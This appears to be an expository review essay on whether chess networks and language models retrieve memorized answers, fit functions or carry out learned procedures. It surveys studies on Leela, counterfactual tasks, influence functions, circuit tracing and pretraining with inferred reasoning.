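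The network may compute the right move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same Leela network would have played after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output was a different move. The signs of look-ahead were still there. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. When the researchers shifted its internal activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Their explanation is that caution is usually right in the training games, so the network learned a preference for safe moves strong enough to override a correct calculation.

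In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in a newer Leela network. It gave a probability of 29% to a queen move that delivers immediate checkmate and 36% to a pawn capture. They traced the low probability of the checkmate to the network giving too much weight to defense, although this finding comes from a detailed study of one position.

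Leela's network could have mapped positions directly to moves, the shortcut described in premise 4, but it seems to have learned some of the inference anyway, presumably because that improved its predictions.

### Better than the players it learned from

Stockfish is a far better teacher than the average writer. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) came closer to a language model's situation by training networks on records of human games. The networks predicted the next character in a list of moves, without the board or the rules. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

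Suppose $k$ players contribute equally, and player $i$ chooses move $y$ in position $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A perfect imitator learns the average:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

If the imitator picks its moves at random with these probabilities, its expected result is the average of the players' results, so it can't beat the best of them. It can do better by always choosing the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote. If every player finds the one good move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves at random, each bad move gets 10%, and the imitator always plays the good one. But if the players all make the same mistake 50% of the time, the imitator makes it every time.

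The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500 when they almost always chose the most probable move. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, whereas players rated 1500 share more of their weaknesses. The stronger players' moves were indeed less varied in positions that came up often.

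The improvement came from removing errors, and Zhang and colleagues say it is not evidence of new ideas. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways for an imitator to beat its sources. The imitator can draw on different experts for different subjects, provided that they mostly write about what they know, and it can combine knowledge that was spread across several experts. The framework does not cover the discovery of skills that nobody in the data has.

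### Closing the gap

Part of the ChessBench network's shortfall came from its design. The network treated the board as a line of text, which puts opposite corners as far apart as possible even though a bishop can move between them in one turn. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built a network whose connections adapt to the way pieces move, and trained it on games that Leela had played with search. With 191 million weights, it reached a rating of 2466 on a scale that fixed the ChessBench network at 2299. It also solved 97.2% of the puzzles, compared with 94.2% for the ChessBench network in the same test, and used about a third as much computation per move. The comparison didn't include any engines that search, so it doesn't show how the new network compares with Leela using search.

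Ye and colleagues trained a network to predict Stockfish's best move together with the positions and moves that should follow, refining the whole sequence over several passes. After training on 100,000 games, it was rated 1995, compared with 1467 for a network of the same size that had learned only the next move and 2689 for Stockfish. In tests with less data, the method needed the positions between moves; with future moves alone, it did worse than predicting only the next move. An ordinary transformer gained much less from the same additional data, so written steps may help only a learner that can use them.

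Miłosz and colleagues trained Monroe's network further by having it play against itself without search and rewarding good results. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its rating rose by at most about 17 points. A version they trained on puzzles alone solved 96.8% but lost 258 rating points, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on puzzle scores. The original network solved fewer puzzles as the checkmates got longer, from 99.9% of mates in one to 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. This decline is not surprising, because the number of possible lines of play grows with every move while the length of a forward pass stays the same.

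### How chess differs from text

Stockfish labelled every ChessBench position by the same method, and a better engine can check its answers. An archive of medical notes, by contrast, has thousands of authors, some of whom were wrong. Every ChessBench question also has the same form: how good is this move in this position? Text contains answers to unstated questions, so a model has to infer from the context what is being answered and for whom.

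A chess position also contains almost everything that matters for the next move. One exception is the rule that a player can claim a draw if the same position occurs three times, since the 77 characters don't record earlier positions. The ChessBench network therefore couldn't detect these draws, so the researchers checked whether a move would trigger the rule and, if it did, set its chance of winning to 50%. They could do this because they knew exactly what information was missing and how it affected the outcome, whereas no such rule can supply the scan missing from the doctor's note.

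## Whether language models retrieve answers or work them out

Ordinary text has no equivalent of Stockfish, the chess engine that can evaluate any position, so researchers have had to look for indirect signs of whether a language model retrieves stored answers, applies a fitted function or runs a procedure it copied. The easiest method is to compare questions that need the same steps but differ in how often people write about them.

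### Common answers and rare ones

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 finding by Razeghi and colleagues that language models did arithmetic significantly better with numbers that appeared more often in their training data. Retrieving memorized answers would explain this, and so would fitting a function to the training examples, since the fit is best where there is the most data. A cleanly copied procedure would not explain it, because it would work equally well on rare and common numbers.

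In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that a model trained to predict the next token (autoregression) should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability has nothing to do with the answer. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, wrapping round from z to a. A shift of 13 turns "clot" into "pybg", and a shift of 12 turns it into "oxaf". The steps for decoding are the same, but a shift of 13 is much more common on the internet.

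GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). Bayes' rule suggests why:

$$P(\text{message} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{message}) \times P(\text{message})$$

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every wrong message, so the second makes no difference. Suppose the model decodes unreliably, and its work on the letters favors the right message over a wrong one by only 4 to 1. If the wrong message is ten times as probable in English as the right one, the combined odds favor the wrong message by 10 to 4. The answer depends more on what people usually write as the decoding becomes less reliable.

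The model can't have stored many of these messages in coded form, so the result is poor evidence that it retrieved stored answers. It looks more like the model follows an unreliable procedure and relies on a fitted function where that procedure fails.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, but the gap between common and rare *tasks* had mostly closed. The model scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at using the second letters, which people hardly ever do. It used far more tokens on the second-letter version, as one might expect if it had partly cached the common version. The accuracy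 gap came back on harder tests. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested automatically generated instructions for carrying out a task and found that, on the cipher, they helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained how to wrap round the end of the alphabet. If so, the models could follow the steps but didn't reliably do so unprompted. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small open models random strings and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, but each model clearly favored some, and different models favored different ones. This isolates the part of an answer that comes from the model's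 prior expectations, although the largest current models may rely on them less.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Wu and colleagues kept the method of a task and changed its assumptions. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) shows that 27 + 62, which is 89 in ordinary arithmetic, is 100 in base 9, which has no digit 9. Anyone who understands carrying can work this out by carrying at nine instead of ten. Adding 7 and 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100.

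In one of eleven such tasks, models had to run programs in an imaginary version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In others, they judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or found chords on a guitar with retuned strings. A simpler question, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9, checked whether the model had understood the change.

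GPT-4 usually passed the check but still did much worse on the altered task. In arithmetic, some scores dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Difficulty alone can't easily explain why all four models Wu and colleagues tested did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer.

Still, the models beat chance on most of the altered tasks, and those that did better on the ordinary version tended to do better on the altered one. Giving them up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but didn't close it. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They also found that as the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, which they attribute to memorization. The model probably had well-practised smaller steps that apply only in base 10, since there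 are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, too many for it to have memorized most of the sums.

A low score in base 9 is weak evidence that a model has no procedure at all. Hutchins's navigators have a good procedure for finding a ship's speed, but it fails if they measure in metres. People would also make more mistakes in base 9 if they had to hurry. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect that people could work out the answers given enough time.

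These were the models of 2023. Later researchers have mostly used related tests instead of repeating the eleven tasks, and several of those tests show a different weakness. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton, gave models well-known puzzles and trivially easy versions of them. A river-crossing puzzle, for example, becomes trivial if the boat has room for everyone. Models trained to reason did very well on the originals but tended to fail the easy versions, in ways that suggested they had memorized the originals. They could solve problems that needed the same logic as the easy versions if the description was different.

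So the models had a method that worked, but a stored solution interfered with it. A software cache makes a similar error, called a false match, when its lookup ignores the one detail that changed. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found similar errors using 215 pairs of mostly elementary-school problems, where the second problem in each pair changed a small but crucial condition. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the problem in all eleven leading models it tested, with only marginal improvement in the newer ones.

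Other researchers have made the what-if questions harder. In the base-9 task, the model learns the new rule and applies it. *Executable Counterfactuals* also used school maths problems in which the model has to infer something hidden from what happened before it can work out what would have happened otherwise. GPT-4o scored 93.1 when it only had to apply a change and 68.6 when it had to make the inference first. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) used open-ended questions about long chains of consequences. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.1. Models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. These scores depend partly on how much an answer covers, so they can't be used to determine whether the 2023 gap in arithmetic has closed.

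### Tracing answers to training documents

Altered tasks show what a model can do but not which training data it learned from. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tested two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, on 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. It then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had contributed to each answer.

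The exact way to measure a document's contribution is to remove it, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changes. Since nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, Ruis and colleagues used an *influence function*, which estimates the change from the trained model:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, \theta)$$

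The last term describes how the loss on document $x$ responds to small changes in the weights $\theta$. The matrix $H$ describes how the total training loss curves around the current weights, and its inverse converts the last term into an estimate of how the document shifted the weights. The first term converts that shift into a change in $f$, the log-probability of the answer. A score of 1 means the document made the answer about 2.7 times as probable.

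For models this large, $H$ is far too big to compute, so the researchers approximated it and left out the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. They checked the method on a smaller training run by removing the documents it ranked as most important and training again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

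For factual questions, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, the researchers looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, they found the answer twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. A search of the data did turn up documents containing the answer to an individual step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents weren't among the influential ones.

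The influential documents explained methods instead. Twenty of the questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. Documents that gave the formula, or code that applied it, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of these questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed. Most factual questions had no such overlap, and neither did most of the control questions, which resembled the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. Stack Exchange, a group of sites where people answer each other's technical questions, supplied about ten times as many of the most influential documents as expected by chance.

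In Bennett's terms, an explanation of how to find slopes contains more wisdom than a list of solved slope problems, because a reader can use it to get any number of answers with little work. Facts don't have this property, since knowing the height of Everest doesn't help a reader work out what year a library opened.

One weakness is that 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the exact answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and such documents would be hard to reconcile with the overlap between questions. The choice of problems seems a more important limit. They used types that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so the findings concern mathematics that the models had mastered. The models also wrote out their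 steps, and a document that demonstrates steps could help with the writing as well as the calculation.

### Following the steps inside a model

Researchers have to look inside a model to see whether it takes intermediate steps that it doesn't write down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the network with 30 million units, called *features*, many of which correspond to a recognizable idea such as Texas or capital cities. They traced which features activated which others, then tested these connections by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

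Researchers gave a language model the incomplete sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it produced "Austin". Tracing showed that the model's Dallas features activated its Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. This suggests the model was not simply repeating a similar sentence from training. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model produced "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, it produced other state capitals.

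The model was therefore taking two steps within a forward pass, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was active at the same time and also contributed to the answer. Each of the two steps was itself a retrieval, because a fact such as Austin being the capital of Texas has to be learned rather than worked out.

A medical example is closer to the doctor's note. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper abdomen and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active although the word wasn't in the prompt. Features for disorders of the bile system were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking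 about decreased appetite, which fits a bile disorder. At least in this textbook case, the model passed through a diagnosis rather than going straight from the symptoms to a reply, and it seems to have represented an alternative diagnosis as well.

To compute 36 + 59, the model used two methods at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used what amounts to a memorized table of one-digit sums, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

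The model had learned the school method from text well enough to describe it, but its training had produced a different method for doing the sum, so in this example it was not simply copying a procedure. It was not just retrieving an answer either, because the same table entry also worked in contexts that look nothing like a sum. In a list of astronomical measurements, the entry helped the model predict that an observation lasting 38 or 39 minutes and starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model work out the year of volume 36. When the researchers swapped in the entry for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

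This mechanism might also explain some of the trouble with base 9. The table of last digits is correct only in base 10, so a model that adds this way can't switch to base 9 just by carrying sooner. GPT-4 may work differently, and nobody has traced the base-9 task in the same way. But the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes errors in basic arithmetic partly to such rules of thumb and partly to limited numerical precision.

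Lindsey and colleagues say that their tools gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. Their approximate copy of the model also leaves out part of what the original does. The examples therefore show that a language model can take unwritten steps, but not how often it does.

### Shalizi's card catalog

Shalizi argues that language models are not reasoning or planning systems. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), the blog post he later expanded into the talk on mechanized tradition, he writes that appearances to the contrary "are all embers of autoregression". He sees the models as a new form of information retrieval, like the card catalogs that once put library users in touch with other people's work. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing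 on hundreds or thousands of letters that other people wrote.

In Shalizi's account of retrieval, a model estimates what text tends to follow a given context, and it pools contexts that look different but tend to have similar continuations. This pooling, which statisticians call smoothing, allows the model to respond sensibly to a prompt that nobody has written before. It also determines which differences between prompts don't affect the model's output. Retrieval in this sense is much closer to a fitted function than to a software cache that looks up stored sentences. It also plausibly explains the puzzle errors, in which a model answers a changed puzzle as if it were the original.

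In the 2026 talk, Shalizi illustrates retrieval with a result from Grosse and colleagues (2023) that he links to a passage in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. Grosse and colleagues used influence functions, a technique that Ruis and colleagues adapted to argue that mathematical reasoning is unlike retrieval. The two uses don't conflict, because an influence score shows only that a document mattered. One has to read the document to see whether it supplied the words, the fact or the method.

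The tracing of the Dallas sentence is more of a problem for Shalizi. A model that identifies Texas first and then Austin is still estimating which text comes next, so his description of what the model estimates still holds. But that description doesn't rule out reasoning, because it doesn't specify how the network computes the estimate, and the network could predict the answer to a two-step question by taking the two steps.

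### Reading nonsense

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, object to comparisons with databases and card catalogs for another reason. They replaced most of the content words in a text with invented ones, as in "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", and asked language models to translate the result into English. Given the surrounding paragraph, which also had most of its content words replaced, models translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair".

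To rule out memorization, the researchers tried a sports article on the day ESPN published it. The disguised version said that a player "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated this as 88 receptions for 884 yards and identified the player's one-year, $12 million contract, but it named the wrong teams. Given a disguised version of a new Reddit post about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw, OpenAI's o3 produced a question about whether MSG is safe to eat in the United States. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", it produced a question about Dutch smoked beef.

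No model could look up these sentences, so it had to use the grammar, the numbers and the few remaining words to narrow down what the passage could be about, and then fill in the rest with whatever usually appears in such passages. The errors fit this account, since the models recovered the *kind* of thing the writer had said but replaced the particulars with typical ones. Although a preference for typical text could only do harm in the cipher test, where the letters determined the answer, the models needed it here because the invented words had no meaning to decode.

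Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is an ingredient of real intelligence, not a substitute for it. They point out that people who can correctly define an even number still sometimes mistake 798 for an odd one. Their demonstrations are striking, but they examine only a few passages in detail and give a rough similarity score for 150 others. The task they use also suits pattern matching unusually well. They argue that human minds reason rigorously by matching patterns with the help of notation, diagrams and language, but a translation exercise is too narrow to support that claim.

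### What can be worked out

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) gives a simple way to separate questions a model can work out from those it must recall. It examined how 23 models respond when a group gives its own answer to an exam question. On subjects where a model can derive the answer, and so can check it by deriving it again, reasoning before replying improved both resistance to the group (by 7.2 percentage points) and acceptance of its corrections (by 9.6 points). On subjects that depend on recall, where a model can check a remembered fact only against the same memory, reasoning made no clear difference to either.

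The evidence favors retrieval for isolated facts, though from weights that have usually absorbed the fact from several documents. When a model writes out mathematics step by step, the evidence favors a copied procedure, and the frequency of a task seems to matter less as models get better at following the steps. Addition in a single forward pass and the translation of nonsense look more like fitted functions with some memorized pieces. The Dallas question combines retrieved facts with a real inference. Famous puzzles are harder to classify, because a model may recite a solution even when it could work one out.

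Language models evidently take the shortcut in premise 4 for some tasks, but for others they have learned a method. They could learn how to calculate the slope of a line because so many people had posted the formula and the code. Writers don't publish the method behind most of their other conclusions.

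## What finished text leaves out

An answer without its method is of limited use to a learner. A well-known competition problem asks for the largest positive integer $n$ for which $n^3 + 100$ is divisible by $n + 10$. The answer is 890, but someone who wants to solve the same problem with $n + 7$ as the divisor needs the derivation. The remainder from dividing $n^3 + 100$ by $n + 10$ is the value of $n^3 + 100$ at $n = -10$, which is $-1000 + 100 = -900$. So $n + 10$ must divide 900, and it is largest when it equals 900. With $n + 7$, the remainder is $-343 + 100 = -243$, so the largest $n$ is $243 - 7 = 236$.

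*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an answer of 890 to illustrate a problem with training on finished text. Some of the most valuable tokens, such as this answer, are the output of many steps of human reasoning. A model of limited size may be able to learn such a token only by memorizing it, which doesn't help it solve other problems.

Writers often leave out the method they used to reach a conclusion, which is an objection to premise 4 of the amortization picture. A learner can easily map contexts to conclusions without the method when similar contexts have similar conclusions, as with swollen calves. But it needs the method when a small change in the question changes the answer completely.

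### One forward pass per token

Someone may have spent an hour on the competition problem, but a language model in training gets one forward pass to predict "890", the same as for the word "the". The model can use any intermediate steps the writer included, because they are in its context, but it has to compensate for missing steps within that single pass.

Transformers are limited in what they can compute in one pass. Imagine five cups in a row and a long list of swaps, such as "second and fifth, then first and third". To find the final order, the network has to combine all the swaps in sequence. It doesn't need a layer for every swap, since it can combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. But under standard assumptions, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can do this correctly for lists of every length. One of those assumptions is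 a widely believed but unproven conjecture.

If the network can write down the order of the cups after each swap, the difficulty disappears, because each new order depends only on the previous one and the next swap. With enough written steps, a transformer can compute anything an ordinary computer can compute in polynomial time. Written steps helped the parity network for a different reason, since its difficulty was in learning the rule. The mismatch in effort is also part of the argument that predicting text can be harder than writing it, and Yudkowsky gives other examples of this.

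### Inferring the writer's thoughts

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) tried to guess the reasoning that writers leave out and put it back, in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. A *latent thought* is the unwritten reasoning and background knowledge behind a passage. In the paper's example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called GPT-4 "humanity's butterfly". To follow the remark, a reader has to know that GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and that a caterpillar uses the food it has gathered to become a butterfly.

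An ordinary language model learns the probability $p(X)$ of a text $X$. Ruan and colleagues' model learns the joint probability of the text and a hidden thought $Z$:

$$p(Z, X) = p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)$$

The text follows from the thought. The same network also learns $q(Z \mid X)$, a distribution over the thoughts that might lie behind a given text. This approximates the true posterior, which is too hard to compute exactly. A single network can learn both distributions because thoughts are written in ordinary language.

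To make the training data, the researchers split each document into passages averaging about eight sentences. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini each passage along with the three before it, and asked for the missing background and reasoning. They then put the resulting thought before or after the passage with equal probability. The network learned to generate a thought and use it to predict the text when the thought came first, and to infer the thought from the text when it came second. A special marker indicated the order, and the prediction loss function stayed the same.

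They tested the method on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, using 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. Every version trained on up to 8 billion tokens in total, so most went through their data several times. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems).

| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated about 16 times | 5.7 | 5.8 |
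| 8 billion tokens of original text without repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with step-by-step reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

The model trained with inferred thoughts did better than the one trained on almost 17 times as much original text. Some of this gain may have come from GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model than TinyLlama, which could have added mathematics that wasn't in the documents. The comparison with step-by-step paraphrases is fairer because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too, in similar quantity. The gain over the paraphrases on MATH was 6 points. It fell to 3 when the researchers mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages, so about half of it seems to depend on having each thought next to the text it explains.

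### The bootstrapping loop

Ruan and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve by generating its own thoughts. TinyLlama first trained on 240 million tokens of text with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. After that it had no stronger model to help. For each passage in a new collection of 1.92 billion tokens, it wrote four candidate thoughts and gave each a weight:

$$w^{(k)} = \frac{p(Z^{(k)}, X)}{q(Z^{(k)} \mid X)}$$

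The numerator is high when a thought is plausible on its own and makes the text probable. The denominator corrects for how likely the model is to produce that thought given the text.

Suppose the text is the clot diagnosis from the calf note. Two candidate thoughts are that sitting still for hours slows the blood in the legs and that muscles sometimes tear. The model proposes the blood-flow thought with probability 0.04 and the muscle thought with probability 0.01, a ratio of 4 to 1. But its joint probabilities for each thought and the text are 0.016 and 0.001, a ratio of 16 to 1, so it proposes the muscle thought too often. Dividing the joint probabilities by the proposal probabilities gives weights of 0.4 and 0.1. If the model has written one of each thought, it therefore picks the blood-flow thought four times out of five. (Real thoughts are much longer and so far less probable, but only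 the ratios matter.) If $q$ were exact, every weight would equal $p(X)$ and the selection would change nothing.

A fresh copy of TinyLlama then trained on the text with the selected thoughts, and the improved model wrote new thoughts for the next round. Because each round used the same text and started from the same model, any improvement between rounds had to come from better thoughts. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and then levelled off, but after extra training on MATH's practice problems, the fourth round brought a further gain. The bootstrapped models also clearly beat models trained on the original text for the same number of tokens. Choosing from more candidate thoughts helped, up to eight, the most the researchers tried.

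GSM8K scores fell over successive rounds, although they stayed above those of models trained on the original text. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text had made the model worse at understanding everyday language. The drop disappeared after training on practice problems.

A model's own thoughts contain no information that wasn't already in the text or the model. But computation alone can give a learner with limited computing power more to learn from, as in Finzi and colleagues' cellular automata.

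### Better prediction of ordinary text

High scores on mathematics tests might only mean that the added thoughts resemble worked solutions. A stricter test is whether the thoughts help a model predict ordinary text that contains none. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reports such an improvement on general web text, and reports that Ruan and colleagues had not found one on mathematical web text.

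Researchers looked for the best model with 300 million weights that they could train on 200 million tokens of web text, however much computing it took. Training on the original text alone gave a loss of 3.55 on unseen web pages. Adding 32 paraphrases of each document lowered the loss to 3.41. They estimate that the model would have needed 1.48 times as much original text to reach that loss without paraphrases.

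They then cut each document into 33 pieces and had another model write a rationale at each cut, explaining how the rest of the document followed from what came before. They call a document with its rationales inserted a *megadoc*. Using megadocs was equivalent to having 1.80 times as much original text. Average accuracy on three tests of science and everyday knowledge rose by 9 percentage points, compared with 5 for paraphrases. Rationales averaged 424 tokens and documents 1,243, so together the rationales for a document were about 11 times as long as the text they explained.

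Kim and colleagues also kept a separate stream of original text in the training mix, which may be one reason they found an improvement where the earlier work had not. The longer documents let them train for about five times as many steps before the model began to overfit. With the settings that were best for paraphrases, megadocs still had an advantage, but adding more rationales no longer increased it.

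Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the rationales, and it could have put facts into them that it had learned from other documents. It has about 27 times as many weights as the model in training and had learned from some 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times as much text. Kim and colleagues report two results that suggest this isn't the whole explanation. A student model five times as large gained more from the added text, which would be surprising if the method worked only by helping a weak model catch up with its teacher. They also got a gain equivalent to 1.64 times as much text by joining the paraphrases of each document end to end, so some of the benefit comes from the arrangement.

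### Thinking as part of training

Wang and colleagues put the thought after each document instead of before it. They trained two models with 8 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. Adding thoughts raised the score on GSM8K from 19.2% to 50.1% and on MATH from 9.1% to 21.8%, even though the model without them was trained on about three times as many documents. A thought that follows a document can't help the model predict that document, so the benefit must come from learning to explain documents in general.

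The thoughts were about 50% longer for texts that needed advanced reasoning than for texts that needed none. Training therefore used more computation on texts that had probably taken the writer more effort, which partly corrects the mismatch between the writer's hour of work and the model's single forward pass. An existing reasoning model generated the thoughts. Wang and colleagues report that the student models could outperform it, and suggest this is possible because explaining a text is often easier than producing one from scratch.

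A method called Reinforcement Pre-Training does without a teacher's thoughts. As *LoopRPT* (2026) describes it, the model writes an output $o_t$, including its reasoning, before it sees the next token $x_t$, and earns a reward $r$ that depends on how well its prediction matches. Training maximizes the average reward over the corpus:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}}\, \mathbb{E}_{o_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})}\big[\, r(o_t, x_t)\,\big]$$

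where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The text itself marks the answers, so any document can serve as an exercise. But the model has to write out several attempts for each prediction, and Wang and colleagues note that this takes substantially more computing than their method. *LoopRPT* applies the idea to looped models, which run the same layers several times before each prediction. This gives them more sequential steps without any extra tokens on the page.

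*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A strong model inserts thoughts into ordinary documents, and the model in training learns to imitate these thoughts. Reinforcement learning then rewards thoughts that another model judges useful.

The objection is partly right, because these methods would not help so much if finished text stored the whole inference. But the methods also show that much of the missing reasoning can be rebuilt from the text. Someone who knows that the answer is 890 can find the derivation much more easily, since any line of reasoning that leads elsewhere is wrong. So the writer's work still saves effort, but the developer has to redo some of the inference. The rebuilt reasoning needn't match what the writer actually thought, because any valid derivation is good enough for learning to solve problems.

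### Circumstances that no reader can work out

A derivation can be rebuilt because the conclusion follows from things a reader can find out. Other omissions are facts about the writer's situation, such as the result of the calf patient's scan. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, considers when their absence matters. Let $C$ stand for everything apart from the text that affects what the writer puts next, including facts, goals and intentions. The text so far is *sufficient* if, once we know it, $C$ tells us nothing more about the next token:

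$$I(X_{t+1};\, C \mid X_1, \dots, X_t) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. People write in response to much more than their own previous words, so this condition often fails.

Corielli shows what happens then with a source that has two hidden states. In one, it strictly alternates between 0 and 1. In the other, it tosses a fair coin for each digit. Suppose the digits so far happen to alternate, and an ideal predictor works out a probability $\pi$ of 0.9 that the source is in the alternating state. It then gives the next alternation a probability of

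$$\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\pi) = 0.95$$

If the source is really tossing coins, the true probability is 0.5, so the predictor's uncertainty should be 1 bit, but it is 0.29 bits. Corielli calls the difference a *sufficiency gap*. More training can't close it, because the predictor already makes the best use of the digits.

However, the predictor is not overconfident on average. When it gives alternation a probability of 0.95, the sequence alternates 95% of the time. For the calf note, the 0.6 probability of a clot is likewise right on average.

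Outside evidence can narrow the gap. Suppose a sensor reports the hidden state correctly with probability $\gamma$, and it reports coin tossing. The predictor should then consider coin tossing more likely than alternation only if $\gamma$ is greater than $\pi$. With $\pi$ at 0.9, a sensor that is right 80% of the time leaves the probability of alternation at 69%, while one that is right 95% of the time lowers it to 32%. Only a perfect sensor closes the gap, and only if the model has learned to use its reports.

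Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, measured a similar gap in real language. They divide the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning $M$, given only the utterance $U$, into two parts:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

$H(M \mid U, C)$ is the ambiguity that remains for a listener who shares the speaker's context, and $I(M; C \mid U)$ is the ambiguity that the context would remove. Their sum limits how often any system that has only the utterance can recover the meaning, however much text it has learned from.

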